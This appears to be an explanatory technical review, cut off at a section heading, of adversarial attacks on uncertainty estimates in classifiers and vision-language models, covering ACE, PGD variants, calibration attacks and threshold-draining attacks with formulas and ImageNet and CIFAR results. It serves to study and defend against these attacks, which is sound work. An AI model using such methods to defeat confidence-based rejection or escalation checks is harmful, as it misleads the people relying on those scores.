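# Whether ensemble, dropout and evidential uncertainty estimates survive adversarial perturbation

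## What do the four uncertainty scores measure, and what counts as attacking them?

A neural network that classifies images or sensor readings often gives each predicted class an uncertainty score, which should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. Engineers use these scores to decide which cases go to a human and, in machines with several sensors, how much weight to give each sensor. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should rely on other sensors for braking when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence. An attacker can make such a car follow a wrong camera prediction over a correct radar prediction by lowering the camera's uncertainty score or raising the radar's.

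An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that an attacker computes to alter the network's output, and that a person looking at the image may not notice. Robustness tests mostly measure whether the predicted class stays correct under such changes. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) points out that this can hide another failure, in which a network becomes harder to fool but more confident in its remaining mistakes. Whether that happens depends partly on the uncertainty score. Four scores are in common use, based on softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and evidential deep learning, and an attacker has to change different quantities to alter each one.

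### Softmax confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, so the confidence is 0.88. It requires no extra computation beyond the prediction itself.

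Whether 0.88 can be taken at face value is a separate matter. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of correct answers, so that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 turn out right. Guo and colleagues found that modern networks are often far from this, usually on the overconfident side. Their measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. For a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the error was 16.5%. Temperature scaling brought it down to 1.3%. The method divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

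confidence = maxₖ softmax(z / T)ₖ

Guo and colleagues choose T to fit a held-out set of labelled examples. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities. In the two-class example, T = 2 turns 0.88 into 0.73. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the entropy of the probabilities (their spread, defined below) increases with T, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that leaves every predicted class unchanged.

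Temperature scaling does little against an attacker. With two classes, every choice of T ranks the inputs in the same order of confidence, so recalibration cannot repair a ranking that an attack has scrambled. With more classes the ranking can change, but nothing ensures that errors move towards the low-confidence end. Fitting T also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, an assumption an attacker can break.

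### Dropout passes and ensemble members

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles replace the single output with several. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, and engineers commonly use it during training to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time and runs the same input through the network M times, which gives M somewhat different probability vectors. A deep ensemble gets its M vectors from separately trained networks. In the recipe of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, every member trains on the whole training set, and the members differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive. Five members is the recommended default. (The recipe also has an optional step, which trains each member on adversarial examples.)

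Both methods average the vectors, and the largest entry of the average gives the predicted class:

p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ

Here pₘ is the vector from pass or member m. The most common score is the predictive entropy, the entropy of this average:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the value runs from 0, when all the probability sits on one class, to ln K, when every class is equally likely. An average can be spread out for two quite different reasons, however. The input may be ambiguous, so that every single output hedges between classes, or the outputs may each be confident and contradict one another. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, write the split as

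H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is the average entropy of the individual outputs. The remaining term, I, is the mutual information, or epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much those outputs disagree. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) describes it as the information about the network's weights gained by learning the true label. If every plausible setting of the weights gives the same answer, the label adds little information about them.

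Three members and two classes are enough to see the difference:

| Outputs of the three members | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1), (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) | (0.633, 0.367) | 0.657 | 0.332 | 0.142 |
| (0.633, 0.367) three times | (0.633, 0.367) | 0.657 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row each member has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and subtracting that from 0.657 leaves 0.332 for disagreement. In the bottom row each member has an entropy of 0.657, so the disagreement is zero. The last column shows another popular score, the variance of each class's probability across the members, averaged over the classes. Smith and Gal showed that it equals, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information. The approximation is fair even in this extreme example, where the class variances sum to 0.284 and the mutual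 information is 0.332. Results for variance and results for mutual information therefore concern nearly the same quantity.

An attacker can erase the disagreement in the top row in more than one way. Changing the third member's prediction to (0.9, 0.1) removes the mutual information and halves the predictive entropy. Moving all three members to (0.633, 0.367) also removes the mutual information, but leaves the averaged confidence and the predictive entropy unchanged. A description of an attack on a deep ensemble is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which score the system uses. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe the ensemble score as the average softmax confidence and the dropout score as predictive entropy, and neither isolates disagreement. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty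 Quantification*, report both variance and entropy. They call the entropy aleatoric, although by the split above it is the total uncertainty.

Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because expected data uncertainty cannot be negative. When the average prediction for one of two classes is 0.99, the predictive entropy is only 0.056 nats, so the mutual information, which measures disagreement, must also be small.

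### Evidence and vacuity

Evidential deep learning tries to separate "these classes are hard to tell apart" from "the network has little to go on" in a single pass. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax with a layer whose outputs cannot be negative, and treat the K outputs as evidence e₁, …, e_K for the K classes. Adding one to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors:

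αₖ = eₖ + 1,  S = Σₖ αₖ,  expected probability of class k = αₖ / S,  vacuity u = K / S

With no evidence, every αₖ is 1, S equals K and the vacuity is 1. Sensoy and colleagues give a ten-class example with 40 units of evidence for the first class and none for the others. S is then 50, the vacuity is 0.2 and the expected probability of the first class is 41/50, or 0.82.

The two rows of the table have a close counterpart in evidential networks. Evidence of 0.9 and 0.1 gives parameters (1.9, 1.1), expected probabilities (0.633, 0.367) and a vacuity of 0.67. Evidence of 189 and 109 gives parameters (190, 110) and the same expected probabilities, but a vacuity below 0.01. The entropy of the expected probabilities is 0.657 nats in both cases. An evidential network therefore offers at least two scores, and an attacker who inflates all the parameters in proportion changes the vacuity but not the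 entropy. This matters when comparing results, because Sournac and colleagues reject inputs by the entropy of the expected probabilities, while other systems may use S or the vacuity.

High vacuity limits the largest expected probability. No Dirichlet parameter can fall below 1, so with K classes and vacuity u, that probability can be at most 1 − u(K − 1)/K. With ten classes and a vacuity of 0.2, the limit is 0.82, the value in Sensoy and colleagues' example. An attack that drives one of ten classes to 99% must therefore lower the vacuity to about 0.011 or less, even if it doesn't target vacuity.

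How well the network's "evidence" reflects real evidence depends on training. Sensoy and colleagues' preferred loss adds the squared error of the expected probabilities, their variance under the Dirichlet distribution, and a penalty on evidence for wrong classes that grows over the first ten rounds of training. All three terms apply to labelled training examples. None of them sets how much evidence a perturbed or unfamiliar input should receive, so the score there depends on how the network extrapolates. Sournac and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that distributions over probabilities have no strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a loss that is minimised only by reporting one's true belief. They add that evidential scores still often rank inputs well in practice.

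### What the attacker may do

An attacker without a limit could replace the whole input, so tests set a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed. The change is usually measured by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, so a perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Budgets are comparable only on the same pixel scale and the same kind of data. Feng and colleagues use 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so no colour value changes by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they use 0.3, or about 77 of the same steps. Both are standard choices, and a score that fails at 0.3 on digits may well hold at 8/255.

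The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

L is a loss that grows as the network f gives less probability to the true class y. The gradient ∇ₓ L shows, for every pixel, which direction raises the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel the full distance ε in that direction. It needs a single gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size s:

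xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + s · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)))

After each step, the projection Proj brings any pixel that differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit. Because the gradient changes along the way, many short steps usually do more damage than one long one, so withstanding only FGSM is weak evidence that a score is robust. PGD also matters for defence. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) frames training as an inner search for the most damaging perturbation and an outer search for weights that keep the loss low despite it.

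Both formulas as they stand are label attacks, built to change the predicted class. An uncertainty attack puts the uncertainty score U in the place of the loss. Ledda and colleagues write it as

minimise γ · U(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Setting γ = 1 gives an overconfidence attack, which lowers the reported uncertainty, and γ = −1 gives an underconfidence attack, which raises it. The predicted class may or may not change. Ledda and colleagues say the overconfidence attack threatens a system's integrity because it lets wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs through. In their example, police trust an automated crowd count made in bad weather. They say the underconfidence attack threatens the system's availability because people stop using outputs that all look unreliable. Their example is a doctor who has to recheck tumour outlines that were fine.

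Neither attack requires the true label. But an attacker who wants to raise confidence on wrong predictions and lower it on right ones needs the label or a good guess at it, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge is a weakness of their method for large-scale use.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defines an attacker's capability by the budget, knowledge and computing effort. A white-box attacker has access to the model, its parameters and any defence, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks the model but may have other kinds of access. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) mentions attackers with a limited number of queries, attackers who see the predicted probabilities or only the predicted class, and attackers with access to the training data. A black-box attacker can build the perturbation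 on substitute networks and hope that it also works on the target, as Galil and El-Yaniv do in their black-box version, where the target network supplies only its predicted labels.

Most evaluations are white-box, meaning they assume a fully informed attacker. Robustness to such an attacker implies robustness to a less informed one, but not the reverse. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds that it is unreasonable to expect the defence algorithm to stay secret. Adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the defence or score they target, are the ones that matter for security.

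Monte Carlo dropout slightly complicates the attack, since even a white-box attacker cannot know which units the next prediction will switch off, so the perturbation has to work on average. Feng and colleagues recommend computing the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. With the usual convex losses, averaging the gradients of the separate losses makes a weaker attack and can make a network look more robust than it is. Attacking dropout also takes more computation. Ledda and colleagues run 150 PGD steps with 30 dropout samples per step, or 4,500 passes through the network for one image. The same number of steps would take 150 passes against a single softmax or evidential network and 750 against a five-member ensemble. On current hardware, the extra computation slows the attacker but hardly prevents the attack.

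### Measuring damage without a right answer

An attack on an uncertainty score is harder to judge than an attack on a label, because a single input has a correct label but no correct uncertainty score. If a network classifies a picture with confidence 0.8 and is right, that one outcome can't show whether the confidence was too low, too high or appropriate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that true uncertainty values are usually unavailable. Ledda and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful if it breaks the statistical link between high uncertainty and wrong predictions. That link exists only across a set of inputs, so any damage to it must be measured over a set.

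Most of the measures depend only on how the scores rank predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv allow a confidence score to take any values, as long as predictions more likely to be wrong get lower scores. The natural test is selective classification, in which a system accepts predictions whose uncertainty is below a threshold and rejects the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold, and the area under it is the AURC, where lower is better.

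A model that gets one of five predictions wrong has 80% accuracy, regardless of how confident it is in each. If the wrong prediction is the least confident, the selective risk is zero at every coverage level except full coverage, where it is 1/5, and the average over the five levels is 0.04. If an attacker makes the wrong prediction the most confident, the risks become 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the average rises to 0.457.

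Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, proved that AURC is an error rate in which each error is weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the fraction of inputs with confidence no higher than its own. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this a defect because a few highly confident mistakes can dominate the result. Their alternative, AUGRC, counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs, including the rejected ones. In the example, averaged over the same five levels, AUGRC rises fivefold, from 0.04 to 0.2, while AURC rises elevenfold. Switching to AUGRC changed how methods ranked on five of the six data sets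 Traub and colleagues tested, and Sournac and colleagues have adopted it. The heavy weighting seems to me less of a fault when evaluating attacks than in ordinary benchmarking, because overconfidence attacks aim to produce confident mistakes.

A simpler measure is the failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. In the example of five, it falls from 1 to 0. Because it ignores accuracy, it isolates what happened to the uncertainty score but can't be used to judge the whole system.

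Feng and colleagues use average selective accuracy, the accuracy on accepted inputs averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Their test set is half clean and half attacked. They give a maximum of 87.5%, a minimum of 12.5% and 50% for random rejection, assuming that accuracy changes linearly until half the inputs are rejected. But with perfect rejection, accuracy over that range follows the curve 0.5/(1 − r), where r is the rejection rate. The exact limits are closer to 85% and 15%, so a score of 15% already means complete failure.

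Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection applies the same idea to inputs of a kind absent from the training data. The network cannot classify them correctly, so a good score causes them to be rejected first. Ledda and colleagues, for instance, test a network trained on CIFAR-10 on 600 CIFAR-10 images mixed with 900 from CIFAR-100, and track accuracy as they remove the most uncertain inputs.

These ranking measures do not detect changes in the scores that preserve their order, but such changes can matter when the scores serve as fusion weights. An attack that halved every uncertainty value from one camera would not change the camera's own ranking, and so would not change its AURC, but it could still change how much weight that camera gets relative to the other sensors.

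### Two meanings of "survive"

An uncertainty score can survive an attack on the label by rising and so flagging the perturbed input, but only if the attack doesn't make the network confident in a wrong class. Smith and Gal had reason to expect Monte Carlo dropout to flag such inputs. If perturbed images lie away from the region that natural images occupy, the training data constrain the network poorly there, and its uncertainty should rise. But by the bounds derived above, an attack that pushes the average prediction close to certainty in a wrong class forces down both the predictive entropy and the mutual information, as Smith and Gal observe. In an evidential network, it also forces down the vacuity.

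An attack can also target the score itself, and the label may stay right. The score survives if it still ranks errors above correct predictions and unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. Feng and colleagues test these two abilities separately. For the first, they add a combined attack, PGD+, which takes 40 steps toward changing the label and another 40 toward lowering the uncertainty, all within one budget.

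A score that rose sharply for every perturbed input would catch every label attack, but it would also let an attacker get a sensor's correct readings rejected at will by adding harmless perturbations. Sournac and colleagues define their objective to rule this out: the prediction should still be accepted if the perturbation leaves the label correct, and uncertainty should rise only if the perturbation causes an error.

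## Can softmax confidence be reordered without changing any label?

An attacker can almost reverse the ranking of softmax confidences without changing any predicted class. Galil and El-Yaniv call their method for this the Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE). They tested it mainly on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which span 1,000 classes. The attack leaves the network's accuracy unchanged, so an operator who monitors only accuracy gets no warning.

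### How ACE works

The attack starts from κ(x), the softmax probability of the class that the network predicts for image x. It handles each image separately:

1. Compute the gradient of κ with respect to the pixels and keep only its signs: η = sign(∇ₓ κ(x)).
2. If the prediction is correct, lower the confidence by moving to x′ = x − εη. If it is wrong, raise the confidence by moving to x′ = x + εη.
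3. Run the network on x′. If the predicted class is the same as before, stop.
4. Otherwise halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the class, leave the image as it was.

The attack is FGSM with the confidence in place of the loss and a direction that depends on whether the network was right. It moves correctly classified inputs towards the decision boundary without crossing it, and misclassified inputs away from it. It computes the gradient only once, so each retry needs just one more pass through the network.

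Step 2 requires the true label, or a good guess at it from another accurate model. Galil and El-Yaniv also describe an attacker who doesn't care whether the network's predictions are correct, such as one who wants a lender's network to be confident in every loan approval.

The other limitation is that ACE takes a single step, which can overshoot if it is long. In one dropout experiment, a budget of 0.05 did less damage than a budget of 0.005 (AURC × 1,000 was 445 at 0.05 and 624 at 0.005). An attacker allowed 0.05 could have used 0.005, so the lower figure reflects a weakness of the attack. ACE results are best read as lower limits on the damage a determined attacker could do.

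### Why reordering is cheaper than flipping a label

The margin m is the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so ranking inputs by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by margin. A signed step of size ε changes the margin by roughly ε‖∇m‖₁, where ‖∇m‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels.

Suppose a correct prediction has margin 2, a wrong one has margin 1, and their gradients have equal norms. To flip the first label, an attacker must move its margin by 2. To make the two margins equal, the attacker only has to lower the first by 0.5 and raise the second by 0.5. Anything more than a quarter of the perturbation needed to flip the first label therefore reverses their order. In general, a swap requires moving each margin by just over (m₁ − m₂)/2, while flipping the correct prediction requires moving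 its margin by m₁. A swap therefore never needs more than half the perturbation of a flip, and it needs very little when the two margins start close together. Gradients differ between real inputs, so this ratio is only a guide.

The budgets in the experiments are correspondingly small. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.0005 is 0.13 of the smallest increment that an ordinary image file can store, which is 1/255. Saving the image would round the change away, so results at this budget apply only to an attacker who can alter pixel values after the software has decoded the image. A budget of 0.005 is 1.3 increments, and the changes survive rounding for images where ACE halved its step size no more than once.

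### The ImageNet results

The table gives AURC × 1,000, with budgets on the 0 to 1 scale. The last two columns are reference points calculated from each model's error rate r. Ranking predictions at random gives an AURC of r, and the worst ranking, which puts every wrong prediction above every right one, gives r(1 − ln r). ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and VGG16 are standard image networks. The dropout rows use the predictive entropy of 30 passes.

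| Target | Source of the gradient | Clean | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | | | | | | |
| One ResNet50 | its softmax | 69.9 | 269 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| Three ResNet50s | their average softmax | 65.3 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 228 | 565 |
| Five ResNet50s | their average softmax | 63.8 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 224 | 559 |
| Ten ResNet50s | their average softmax | 63.0 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 222 | 556 |
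| MobileNetV2 | its softmax | 89.7 | 377.3 | 624.8 | 282 | 638 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout | dropout entropy | 94.4 | 323.1 | 587.6 | 282 | 639 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout | plain softmax | 94.7 | 343.2 | 622.9 | 283 | 640 |
| VGG16 | its softmax | 80.5 | 361.7 | 572.3 | 265 | 617 |
| VGG16, dropout | dropout entropy | 85.8 | 312.8 | 433.9 | 266 | 619 |
| VGG16, dropout | plain softmax | 86.0 | 333.7 | 502.9 | 267 | 619 |
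| **Black-box** | | | | | | |
| One ResNet50 | ten other ResNet50s | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 240 | 582 |
| Five ResNet50s | other ResNet50s | 63.8 | 82.7 | 279.1 | 224 | 559 |
| Five ResNet50s | foreign architectures | 63.8 | 74.6 | 182.1 | 224 | 559 |
| MobileNetV2 | ten ResNet50s | 89.7 | 104.3 | 236.9 | 282 | 638 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout | ten ResNet50s | 94.5 | 104.4 | 212.6 | 282 | 639 |

At 0.0005 in the white-box setting, the single ResNet50 is already worse than a random order, so a system that rejected its least confident predictions would do better to reject at random. The ensembles are damaged but still useful, since their values of 154.8 with five members and 133.7 with ten are well below the random values.

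At ten times that budget, the ensembles' advantage almost disappears. The figures for one, five and ten networks are 555, 523 and 511, all within 10% of the worst possible value. About 26 of the 45 points between one network and ten reflect the ensemble's higher accuracy, which lowers the worst possible value. Galil and El-Yaniv also plot the curve for EfficientNetB0, another standard network, and at this budget almost all of its 20% most confident predictions are wrong.

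Gradient averaging probably explains why ensembles resist the attack at first. To first order, a step of size ε moves the average confidence by at most ε times the norm of the members' average gradient. That norm is smaller than the average of the members' own norms whenever their gradients have opposite signs on some pixels. This makes the attack less efficient, but a larger budget compensates. The attack could also take larger steps without changing the ensemble's label. After the halving, the average step at 0.005 was 0.0033 for ten networks and 0.0022 for one.

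Dropout helps much less. At 0.0005 it improves MobileNetV2's figure from 377 to 343, still worse than random, whereas five networks in place of one cut the ResNet50 figure by 42%. (Other experiments, discussed later, rank ensembles and dropout the other way round.)

To get the 343, Galil and El-Yaniv took the attack's gradient from the plain softmax, with dropout switched off, and then measured the damage to the dropout entropy. Attacking that entropy directly gave only 323. The direct attack was slightly stronger at a budget of 0.00005, but the indirect one usually did more harm at larger budgets. The one exception was VGG16 with ten passes at 0.005, where the direct attack reached 521 and the indirect one 408. Variance across ten passes, which measures disagreement, was just as vulnerable. For MobileNetV2 at 0.005, the figure went from about 120 to 624 under the indirect attack and to 453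 under the direct one.

They suspect that softmax gives more direct control over the margin. Testing a defence by attacking only the score in use can make it look more robust than it is. They also conclude that more dropout passes weaken a direct attack, but the evidence is thin and comes mostly from VGG16 at 0.005 (521 with ten passes, 434 with thirty). MobileNetV2 scores 588 with either number of passes.

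In the black-box setting, the attack is stronger when the attacker's substitute networks resemble the target. At a perturbation size of 0.005, substitutes with the target's architecture raise the five-network ensemble to 279, past the random baseline of 224. Substitutes with different architectures (EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG) raise it only to 182. At 0.05, both exceed the baseline, reaching 381 and 291. Keeping the architecture secret therefore means the attacker needs a larger perturbation to pass the baseline, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

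SelectiveNet, which has an extra output that learns which inputs to reject, was also vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, the VGG16 version made errors on 0.67% of the inputs it accepted. At a perturbation budget of 0.005, that error rate rose to 7.7% when the attack targeted the rejection output directly. It rose to 8.3% when the attack targeted the softmax, so the indirect attack was again stronger.

The other was an EfficientNetB0 trained partly on adversarial examples. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that this training brings no significant robustness, which seems too harsh for the smallest budgets. At a budget of 0.0005, its AURC was 145, against 292 for the ordinary version. At 0.005, the benefit had disappeared (570 against 553). The training method, AdvProp, was designed to improve ordinary recognition, so this is a weak test of adversarial training as a defence.

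### Attacks on calibration

ACE disrupts the ranking of confidence scores. An attacker can also damage their calibration, but a high calibration error after an attack doesn't prove that wrong predictions now rank above correct ones.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, turned ACE into a family of four attacks:

maximise a · L(f(x + δ), c) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and an unchanged predicted class

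L is the cross-entropy loss, a is +1 or −1, and c is either the true class or the predicted class. The most damaging version of the attack increases the loss on the true class. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, it raised the calibration error of an ImageNet ResNet50 from 3.7% to 47.2%.

The two versions that use the predicted class need no true labels. Lowering confidence everywhere brought the calibration error to 25.2%, and raising it everywhere brought it to 23.7%. The second figure is probably the most that raising confidence can produce, because a network that is certain of everything has a calibration error equal to its error rate, and the ResNet50 that Galil and El-Yaniv used is wrong on 24% of the same images. Neither version is designed to rank wrong predictions above correct ones, which is the purpose of using the true label.

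*Calibration Attacks* covers the most ground on the attack side. In it, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) define four attacks, all of which keep the predicted class:

- The underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the two highest probabilities.
- The overconfidence attack raises the highest probability towards 1.
- The maximum miscalibration attack applies the first to correct predictions and the second to wrong ones, which is ACE's goal with many steps in place of one.
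- The random confidence attack picks a target confidence at random for each input, so the scores look less extreme but mean very little.

The main version of the attack is black-box. It randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it moves the confidence in the intended direction without changing the predicted class. It uses the network's probabilities, while ACE's black-box version uses a substitute network instead. The perturbation budget is 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255, and each attack runs for at most 1,000 iterations on 500 test images.

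For a ResNet-50 with 88% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the maximum miscalibration attack raised the calibration error from 0.052 to 0.606, using a median of about 42 queries per image. The theoretical limit on this error for accuracy q and K classes is 1 − q/K. In the worst case, wrong predictions have confidence 1 and contribute 1 − q to the error, while correct ones have confidence 1/K and contribute q(1 − 1/K). The limit for this network is 0.99, well above the error the attack reached. On German traffic signs, the error rose from 0.019 to 0.419. The overconfidence attack alone did little harm to the calibration of these accurate networks, and it even improved the calibration of a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 because that network had been underconfident.

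Obadinma and colleagues found these perturbations harder to detect than ordinary label attacks, though not in every setting. On CIFAR-100, a detector called SpectralDefense separated clean images from ordinary black-box attacks with an AUROC of 100%, but its AUROC fell to 72% against the maximum miscalibration version. On traffic signs, the same detector still reached 99% when the attack was white-box.

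Later work on graph networks found a weakness in the underconfidence attack. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as accounts in a payment network, and the attacker adds or removes connections instead of changing pixels. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, observe that shrinking the gap between the top two probabilities leads at best to a tie between two classes, whereas complete uncertainty among K classes would give each a probability of 1/K. Near the tie, the second class easily overtakes the first, which changes the label and forces the attack to stop. The ResNet-50 results fit this account, since the underconfidence attack left average confidence at 0.465 with 100 classes, where the minimum is 0.01.

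Dang and colleagues instead push the output towards the uniform distribution. If a step changes the label, their loss switches to restoring it, and they keep several candidate graphs so that the search doesn't get stuck. In tests against five calibration methods on four data sets, the attack substantially raised calibration error while preserving accuracy. Their theory predicts that accurate models and problems with many classes are more vulnerable. For example, a perfect underconfidence attack leaves a calibration error of q − 1/K, where q is the model's accuracy and K is the number of classes, so the error grows with both.

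Other work uses calibration attacks to develop defences. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) trains networks on correctly classified images whose confidence an attack has lowered. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large the calibration error of medical image classifiers can become under small perturbations.

### Does temperature scaling help?

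With two classes, temperature scaling has no effect on ACE. Confidence increases with the margin at every temperature T, so its gradient has the same signs as the margin's gradient, and the attack produces the same perturbed image.

With more classes, the confidence depends on the gaps between the top logit and all the others:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−(z₁ − zⱼ)/T))

Here z₁ is the top logit and j runs over the other classes. At low temperatures the smallest gap dominates the sum, and at high temperatures all the gaps count. Two inputs can therefore change places:

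| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, 0) | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The first input has one close competing class and one distant one. At temperature T = 1, the close class makes the softmax confidence lower for the first input than for the second, but at T = 2 the first input has slightly higher confidence.

Researchers disagree about how much temperature scaling improves confidence ranking on clean data. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) examined 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that it mostly improved both ranking and calibration. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that calibration methods which only rescale the scores rarely change the ranking much, and that better ranking requires scores built on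 richer information. Even if temperature scaling does improve the ranking, a single T cannot separate an input whose confidence an attacker has lowered from one whose confidence was already low.

Direct tests under attack support this. In experiments by Obadinma and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the ResNet-50's clean calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 0.052 to 0.034. Under the maximum miscalibration attack, the error was 0.643 with temperature scaling and 0.606 without it. On the traffic signs, the error under the same attack was 0.396 with temperature scaling and 0.419 without it.

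Their own remedy, compression scaling, looks far better. It maps low confidences into a narrow band of high ones, and the calibration error on CIFAR-100 after the attack was only 0.218. But the method relies on the network being accurate. If a network is right 88% of the time, giving every prediction a confidence of 0.88 makes the calibration error zero but gives no information about which predictions are wrong. A low calibration error after compression therefore doesn't show that the method restores the order of the confidences, which a system needs if it rejects its least confident predictions.

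An attacker can also build the temperature into the attack. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a small network on a device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the image to a larger cloud network. The designers had calibrated the small network with an undisclosed temperature. Gu and colleagues recovered this temperature, about 2.13, by comparing the published probabilities with the uncalibrated logits.

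The calibration worked well, cutting the error from 14.8% to 2.3%. But a 40-step PGD attack that differentiated through the temperature, with a budget of 8/255, raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. The attack was not constrained to preserve labels, and many of the small network's predictions changed. It shows that a well-calibrated score can be easy to push below a threshold, which is a weaker result than reordering scores without changing any label.

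### Reordering without the true labels

ACE's main practical limitation was that it needed true labels. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) largely remove this limitation in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They attacked four models that answer questions about images, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and requiring every character of the model's written answer to stay the same. They saved each perturbed image in 8-bit form before checking it, so rounding cannot undo the result.

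On clean images, seven confidence scores separated right from wrong answers with a median AUROC between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the question set. The seven included the probability of the answer's words, the one most similar to softmax confidence. An attacker who knew which answers were right lowered every median to 0.09 or less, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every wrong answer scores higher than every right one.

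The version of the attack without labels uses the model's clean confidence as a stand-in for correctness, lowering high confidence scores and raising low ones. For the two scores on which Khanmohammadi and colleagues could test this fairly, the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. The better a score works on clean inputs, the more an attacker can gain by inverting it. Completely reversing an order with an AUROC of 0.8 leaves 0.2, while reversing one with 0.6 leaves 0.4.

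The attacks also undermine decisions about which answers to accept. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. When the attack targeted the acceptance score itself, using the threshold gave lower accuracy than accepting every answer, for all twelve combinations of model and question set. The average area under the risk-coverage curve rose from 0.30 to 0.80.

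A separate model that checks the answers gave some protection, as foreign substitutes did against ACE. Its average AUROC was 0.66 on clean images. Under attack, this fell to 0.57 when the attacker had no access to the checking model, 0.48 when the attacker could query its score, and 0.29 when the attacker had its gradients.

The attack needs gradients from the model it targets and must be computed separately for each image, and its perturbations transfer poorly to other models. Compressing the images as JPEGs at quality 50 also removed between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which the attacker could move the confidence.

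## Does Monte Carlo dropout expose adversarial inputs?

Monte Carlo dropout flags many adversarial inputs that only just cross a decision boundary. It misses most inputs that PGD pushes deep into a wrong class, even when the attack is designed only to change the predicted label. Early papers reported better results, partly because they tested weak attacks and partly because of programming errors.

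### Why the passes should disagree

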